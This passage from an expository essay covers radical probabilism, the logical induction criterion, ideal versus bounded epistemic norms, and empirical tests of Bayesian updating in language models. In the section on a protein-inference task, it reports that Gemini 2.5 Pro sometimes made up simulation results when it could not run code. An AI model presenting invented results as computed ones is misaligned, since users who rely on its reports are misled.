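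Radical probabilism permits more ways of updating than conditioning does, so one critic asked how it could guarantee things that conditioning doesn't. The guarantees come from the logical induction criterion, which rules out some agents that update by conditioning, such as one whose credence in a sentence swings forever as it conditions on one theorem after another.

### Hidden evidence from computation

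Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, replied to Demski that such an update is equivalent to ordinary conditioning on hidden evidence. In Kosoy's framework, an agent observes the outputs of programs as well as the outside world. Its beliefs about the outside world, taken alone, may seem to change for no reason, but the agent is conditioning on the results of its computations.

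Suppose a lottery ticket wins if its number matches a distant digit of π, and an agent holding a ticket computes the digit overnight. By morning, its credence that the ticket has won has changed, though it has received no outside information. On Kosoy's account, the agent has learned "my program printed 7", a finite record that an agent with a suitable computable prior can condition on as usual.

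Demski agreed that we can think of a radical probabilist as a Bayesian with a side channel, but preferred a theory that doesn't have to specify what passes through the channel. This is hard to specify for a logical inductor because more than one set of prices may satisfy the market maker's condition, so even a full list of the traders' strategies doesn't determine which set the agent will adopt. The agent would have to condition on the new prices themselves, which it can't do until it has computed them.

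Kosoy's account also can't treat a logical inductor's prices as a Bayesian's credences. Conditioning a coherent prior always gives coherent credences and never raises a credence from zero, whereas the prices are often incoherent and can rise from zero. The account would instead have to treat the logical inductor as a program whose output some other agent observes. Demski asked whether an agent of Kosoy's kind could always imitate a radical probabilist in this way. Kosoy was fairly sure that it could, but agreed that learning would be slow and take a lot of computation if the agent treated all its hypotheses as black boxes. They therefore disagree more about whether a description in terms of conditioning is useful than about whether one exists.

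Kosoy also asked why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent if nobody can make those trades in the agent's actual environment. Kosoy thinks standards for belief should come from what helps an agent act well. Demski accepted this as a weakness of the criterion, but thought the many attractive properties that follow from it counted strongly in its favour.

### What the criterion leaves open

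The criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still satisfy it if we set every price on day 23 to zero. The same is true if we change the prices on any finite number of days.

No program can compute how long an agent must wait for its prices to become accurate. Suppose one could compute, for any sentence and margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem of PA. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is outside the margin after the computed day. A sentence that is not a theorem has a limiting price below $1, so its price eventually fails this check. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA.

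The construction is also extremely slow. If the firm's strategy mentions 100 sentences, the market maker may have to check 2¹⁰⁰ assignments of truth values for each list of prices it tries. If the firm lists traders in order of program length, a trader with a thousand-bit program may not start trading until around day 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A stricter limit on the traders' running time would make it faster, but the agent would learn fewer patterns.

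A logical inductor doesn't choose what to think about or what to do. One could add a rule that picks the action with the highest expected utility, given that the agent takes it. But a trade on what would happen if the agent took some action has no effect unless the agent takes it. If the agent wrongly expects an action to be disastrous and therefore avoids it, traders who know better can't profit by correcting the price. AIXI has a similar problem with actions it never tries.

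Demski argued informally that an agent with this rule would avoid one known trap, in which it wants to press a button at some point but keeps putting it off because pressing it tomorrow would be just as good. If the agent never pressed the button, it would have to become certain that it would do so later, and Demski doubted that its prices could reach that certainty. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem.

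### Consistency with early beliefs

Conditioning keeps an agent's later credences consistent with its earlier ones. In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth argues that this consistency can conflict with learning if pushed far enough. The argument is directed at updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced. An updateless agent follows the policy its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, given its beliefs at the time. In Dai's version, these include beliefs about mathematics.

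According to Wyeth, an updateless agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it "at one point was wrong about math". Suppose the agent starts out certain that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, and then sees the two factors that Frank Cole found. It still judges its policies by its early beliefs, which rule out such factors, so it may keep betting that the number is prime.

Wyeth doesn't reject Bayesian reasoning in general, and thinks agents with reasonable priors will tend to agree eventually. An updateless agent is worse off because it keeps acting on its earliest beliefs, perhaps even those it would have held before it knew anything about its world. Wyeth grants that a carefully chosen prior might make almost all commitments look bad until the agent has learned enough. Wyeth also considers an agent that chooses its future policy using everything it currently knows. This agent can take account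 of the mathematics it has done so far, but it may still make bad commitments if it can modify itself as soon as it exists.

A logical inductor can recover from early pricing mistakes. If it prices "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" at $1 on day 23 and the deductive process later releases a refutation, the price must tend to zero, because otherwise a trader could keep selling the share at a profit. The logical induction criterion constrains prices only in the long run, so it permits any mistake on day 23 and never requires later prices to be consistent with that mistake.

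## Which idealizations describe real learning systems

The logical induction criterion permits any mistake on a given day, while the classical Bayesian ideal permits none. Neither standard gives much guidance on how a person or a computer should answer a question in limited time. Philosophers disagree about whether a standard applies to agents if none of them can meet it.

### Norms that nobody can follow

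In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) defends such standards by comparing them to library rules. Kerry ought to return her books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, because "ought" refers to the best of the open possibilities, and the second treats more of Kerry's circumstances as fixed. According to Carr, ideal epistemology is about what someone ought to believe when we treat none of her cognitive limits as fixed. The rule to update by conditioning therefore applies even to people who can't follow it. If they have forgotten some of their evidence, the fallback rule is to condition on what they remember.

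Carr thinks that any less demanding standard is partly arbitrary. We usually excuse people for having limited memory or calculating slowly, but not for being overconfident, though overconfidence may be just as common. Carr finds no principled line between the two kinds of limit. We also don't adjust the standard for one person's delusions, whereas ethics does adjust duties to a person's means, since only someone who has billions can have a duty to donate them.

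Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, answers that cognitive architecture provides a principled line between limitations that excuse an agent and those that do not. An agent's architecture consists of the features of its mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. It includes the capacity of working memory but not its current contents. Slow calculation is therefore an excuse, but overconfidence is not, because the same architecture could have produced a better opinion. An agent may also be excused from a calculation within its powers if it would take too much time away from other things. Thorstad accepts that what is rational therefore varies from one agent to another.

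Lopez-Wild looks for a position between these two. He treats only one limit as fixed, which is what a Turing machine could do with unlimited time and memory. This limit is the same for people, computers and dogs, so the standard doesn't depend on context. He concludes only that nobody has a duty to follow rules that no program can follow, not that people ought to avoid following them.

### From "no program can" to "no norm"

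Carr can accept this conclusion about an "ought" that treats computability as fixed and still say that the ideal "ought" applies to us. But even if every "ought" implies "can", we have to be careful about exactly what no program can do.

No program can condition every joint distribution, but this excuses an agent only in the cases that its own method can't handle. An agent whose own distribution is easy to condition should still condition it, just as a student should get 7 × 8 right even though no program can answer every question in arithmetic.

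An agent that can't follow a rule exactly may also be able to approximate it. But Carr points out that the second-best option need not be the one that most resembles the best. In Osherson, Stob and Weinstein's naming task, for example, a crude learner that ignores most of the evidence succeeds, while every computable Bayesian fails. Thorstad starts from a standard such as accuracy, rather than an ideal state to imitate, and asks which of the processes available to the agent best meets that standard.

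Turing machines are also arguably far too powerful to represent real reasoners. This objection affects the claim that computability is the right limit for norms, but not the impossibility results. Checking a set of sentences with 300 independent parts by truth table can require 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If "ought" implies "can", we have no more duty to do this than to solve the halting problem. The principle that leads Lopez-Wild to Turing machines therefore also leads to Thorstad's narrower limits, which vary between agents.

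Complexity theory offers limits in between, and Leike and Hutter cite several results about planning. If an agent can see the full state of a finite environment, it can plan in polynomial time. If part of the state is hidden, deciding whether any plan achieves a given expected reward can be as hard as any problem that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is true even if the agent's actions only gather information. With an unlimited horizon, no program can decide whether such a plan exists.

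Unlike these machines, a real learning system such as a language model with fixed weights and a fixed context window accepts only finitely many inputs. Any function with finitely many inputs is computable, because a program can store the answers in a table. Such a table could even contain the correct answers to the first million halting questions. The theorems rule out a general method for producing these tables at every size, so they limit how the system can be built more than what it can compute.

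### Three checks for an idealization

Whether or not an ideal binds us, it can tell us about a machine with finite time and data only if some procedure approaches it. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit-computable, because otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research". A limit-computable ideal has an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer.

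Limit-computability alone doesn't tell us how close the answer at a finite stage is to the limit, so a useful ideal should also come with a known error at some finite stage. Finally, it should predict something we can measure, since otherwise no observation could show that a real system departs from it.

The table applies these checks to four common idealizations.

| Idealization | Procedure that approaches it | Known error at a finite stage | Something to measure |
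|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite record | Conditioning on longer and longer records | For some events, with high probability | Whether updates drift in a predictable direction |
| Exact observation | Reading more digits, where the posterior is continuous | With independent noise of known density | Whether further digits stop mattering |
| Universal prior | Running more programs for longer | None for individual predictions | Total score against a computable rival, up to a constant |
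| Closure under logical consequence | Following a logical inductor's prices | None that a program can compute in general | Whether probabilities respect particular entailments |

Infinite records and exact observations describe real learning systems well when a program can compute how quickly the finite updates converge. The universal prior describes them less well because the constant in its score guarantee depends on the choice of universal machine. Its defenders can therefore explain almost any disappointing score on a finite data set by choosing a different machine. Closure under logical consequence has no general error bound, but some of its requirements are easy to test. For example, a system should not give a film a higher probability of being rated at least 95% than of being rated at least 90%.

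Some computable constructions also depend on unlimited precision. Belot's near-half priors can encode a prediction as a probability of 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁰⁰¹. Just above 1/2, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a system that stores probabilities in this format would round that probability to exactly 1/2.

### What a language model conditions on

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives a probability for every finite text. This defines a computable measure, and apart from rounding, the model's predictions are exactly its conditional probabilities. In that sense, any language model with fixed weights conditions perfectly on finite records, even if it has learned nothing useful.

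People who deny that language models are Bayesian must therefore mean something else, perhaps that a model's predictions don't match those of a Bayesian who treats the data in a particular way, or that the probabilities it states in words are inconsistent with each other.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether in-context learning matches the behavior of a Bayesian agent that considers the order of the data irrelevant. Such an agent gives the next observation and any later one the same distribution. Its current prediction therefore has the martingale property, meaning that it equals the average of the agent's possible future predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

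For example, an agent with the coin prior that has seen three ones assigns probability 17/18 to the fourth bit being a one. If it is a one, the probability that the fifth bit is a one rises to 33/34. If it is a zero, that probability drops to 1/2. The weighted average is (17/18)(33/34) + (1/18)(1/2) = 17/18, so the agent doesn't expect its prediction to change on average.

A coherent agent's credence in any fixed proposition has the same property, but its prediction for the next observation may not if order matters. For example, an agent certain that ones and zeros alternate may predict a one now and a zero after that, and no bookmaker can exploit it. A model that fails Falck and colleagues' test therefore doesn't treat the data as exchangeable, but its probabilities for texts may still be coherent.

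### Tests of the martingale property

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed each model 50 tosses of a coin whose chance of a one was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The model then generated 25 or 100 further tosses, using its own output as additional data. They repeated this many times and checked whether the average prediction stayed the same, allowing for the variation expected in samples from an ordinary Bayesian model.

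Most models mostly passed over 25 coin tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent over 100 tosses. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when it observed 100 numbers from a bell curve centred on −1 and generated 50 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task in ordinary language about 80 patients with or without a symptom and a disease. Using a different prior for the comparison would hardly have changed the results of the coin experiment, because 50 tosses outweigh most priors.

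Falck and colleagues suggest that longer runs are harder partly because departures from Bayesian prediction accumulate, even if the chance of one at each step is small. With a 1% chance per step, the probability of at least one departure is about 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They limited the length of the runs for this reason. Such errors matter if a drug company uses a model to fill in missing trial results, because the model's forecast for a patient could depend on the order in which it fills them in.

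Later work is more favourable in some settings. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gupta and others found that language models can update in a Bayesian way on coin tosses if they see enough of them, even from a biased starting point. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) attributes the effect of irrelevant reordering to the way transformers encode each token's position. It also finds that the models' predictions are closer to a Bayesian's than to the observed frequencies, especially when there is little data. For instance, after three ones in a row, the observed frequency of ones is 100%, while a standard Bayesian rule gives a probability of 87.5% that the next value is also a one.

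*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a more ordinary task, in which Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with all their earlier answers in view. A model's own answers contain no new evidence, so its probabilities shouldn't shift on average, but on 50 questions from three benchmarks they did shift at first. In the paper's detailed example, the average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then became stable. The drift was much smaller if the prompt already included a few independent answers from the same model.

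The early drift lowered accuracy. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues used the average of its repeated answers. Starting with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. But it also increased the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from about 0.13 to 0.20, so the more stable probabilities were not better calibrated. Keeping the five independent answers and fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones reduced the gap to 0.07.

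Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient. A model that always gives each answer a probability of one quarter satisfies it. Stable averages are also weaker evidence of Bayesian updating than the property itself, because upward drift after some sequences of answers can cancel out downward drift after others.

### Predictable changes during reasoning

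He et al. measured whether a model's opinion changes in a predictable direction as it reasons. They used forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A second model, such as GPT-4o, rated the confidence expressed at the start and end of the reasoning. The Martingale Score is the slope from a linear regression of the change in confidence on the initial confidence. With a score of 0.1, an answer that starts at 80% confidence moves, on average, 5 percentage points further upward than one that starts at 30%.

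He and colleagues found positive scores across many models, prompts and types of question, and call this belief entrenchment. On questions with known answers, higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. Random errors in the initial ratings can't explain the positive scores. If a rating is too high by chance, the measured change from it tends to be too low, which pushes the slope downward.

An agent that updates correctly could still get a positive score if its initial probabilities were poorly calibrated. The martingale property holds in expectation under the agent's own probabilities, but the score is an average over real questions. Suppose an agent is too cautious, so that events to which it initially gives 70% happen 90% of the time, and events to which it gives 30% happen 10% of the time. Good evidence will then tend to push its high probabilities up and its low ones down, even if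 it conditions perfectly. The score therefore depends on both how well the agent updates and how well calibrated it was to begin with.

### Probabilities stated in words

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares how language models update the probabilities they assign to propositions when given evidence. Among pretrained-only models from five families, the larger and more capable ones were more consistent with Bayes' theorem.

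Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether the probabilities given by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B allowed Dutch books. Each of their 30 scenarios asked for the probabilities of related future events. Those probabilities should sum to 1 when exactly one of the events must happen, stay the same when the wording changes but the event doesn't, and never be higher for an event than for one of its consequences. When the questions appeared in separate conversations, most models violated each of these requirements in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions appeared in one conversation, Gemini's answers allowed a Dutch book in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma's in one.

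A bookmaker could therefore make a sure profit by placing bets in different conversations. But separate conversations share only the model's weights and not its earlier answers, so a single conversation is closer to the situation in the Dutch book argument, where one agent can see all its prices. These tests also cover only a few simple entailments, so they don't show whether a model's probabilities are consistent with consequences that take a long proof to discover.

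*From Prompts to Posteriors* also tested updating in an invented world of proteins. The model received the prior probabilities of eight types of protein and a full description of how each would behave in six possible experiments. It chose an experiment, saw the result, updated its probabilities, and repeated this up to six times. Filbry and colleagues ran this test 40 times for each model and compared the model's probabilities with the exact posterior. They also ran 40 games of twenty questions about animals, where the comparison used the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal.

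Five models that had to answer without reasoning did badly in both tasks. On average, their final probability for the correct answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Reasoning made a large difference for the three models that allowed it. Their posteriors in the protein task were nearly exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's performance. In the game of twenty questions, Gemma's updates were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

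In a harder version of the protein task, the likelihoods had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but without a way to run one, it sometimes made up the results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and its posteriors were close to the correct ones.

These failures have little to do with uncomputability. Every posterior in the protein task is computable, and random simulation can approximate it with an error we can estimate. A model that answers at once has a fixed amount of computation, which may be too little for the task, while a model that can reason or run code can use as much as the problem requires, up to some limit. The better results also depend on a complete description of the prior and the likelihoods, which scientists rarely have. The task therefore tests whether a model can apply Bayes' rule more than whether it would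 start from sensible hypotheses.

It is also unclear how far a model's stated probabilities reflect what it will do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully report the beliefs it acts on even if those beliefs violate the probability axioms. Testing whether a model's stated beliefs are coherent therefore does not test whether it acts on them.

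### Finite context windows

No language model with a fixed context window can learn from data and also satisfy the martingale property forever. Suppose a model's predictions depend only on the last N tokens and give every token a positive probability. If the model generates text forever, every possible window of N tokens appears infinitely often with probability one. If different windows led to different predictions, the prediction would therefore keep changing. But predictions with the martingale property converge with probability one, so the prediction must be the same for every window, and the model learns nothing from its data.

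For example, suppose an agent applies Laplace's rule of succession to only the last 1,000 tosses of a coin. If 500 of them were ones, it gives another one a probability of 1/2. If the oldest of those tosses was a one, the agent will forget it after the next toss, so its expected next prediction is about 0.4995. The agent can therefore predict that its probability will tend to fall. An agent that remembered every toss, or just the total counts, would not have this problem.

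Experiments can fairly test the martingale property only while all the data fit in the model's context window. The coin experiment used at most 150 tosses, which fit, so forgetting doesn't explain the violations that Falck and colleagues found. A model that satisfied the property within its window might still not converge on an infinite record.

### Networks trained on the output of programs

Researchers can also try to train a network to imitate a particular ideal. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes networks trained on data from universal Turing machines. The goal was to do the computationally intensive part of Solomonoff induction during training, so that the network could then predict quickly. The paper concludes that such data can help networks learn universal prediction strategies.

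The method makes sense because training penalizes a network by its logarithmic score. Suppose that, among the random programs that print a certain record, those that continue with a one have three quarters of the total weight. The average penalty is then lowest if the network assigns a probability of 3/4 to a one, which gives about 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a probability of 1/2. A network that reached the lowest possible average penalty on every record would therefore predict exactly as a Bayesian would with a prior based on those programs, without having been programmed to use Bayes' rule.

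In practice, whoever generates the data has to stop each program at a time limit, so the network's target is a computable prior. This prior approaches the universal prior as the limit grows, but the size of the remaining error is unknown. A low average penalty is also weak evidence that the network predicts the output of rare programs well. If random bits choose the programs, a particular 30-bit program appears only about once in a billion samples, so a network can do very well on average while predicting that program's output badly. The universal prior's score guarantee, by contrast, covers every record.

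*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a related theoretical case that ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction. It treats a model, together with the pseudo-random numbers that select its output, as a specific deterministic Turing machine. But Sterkenburg's objection that any computable predictor can count as such an approximation applies here too. The theory could predict how a language model will behave only if it specified the universal machine and how close the approximation is.

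Putnam's argument is also more damaging for a network with a fixed window. Suppose the network reads the last N bits, and a program always adds the bit that the network considers less likely. Each new bit depends only on the N bits before it, and there are only 2ᴺ possible windows, so the stream eventually repeats. The network therefore never learns this periodic stream, although the period may be as long as 2ᴺ bits. For example, a predictor that reads one bit and always expects it to repeat is wrong about every bit of 010101… after the first. A system that can save notes and reread them can avoid this particular failure while it has room for them.
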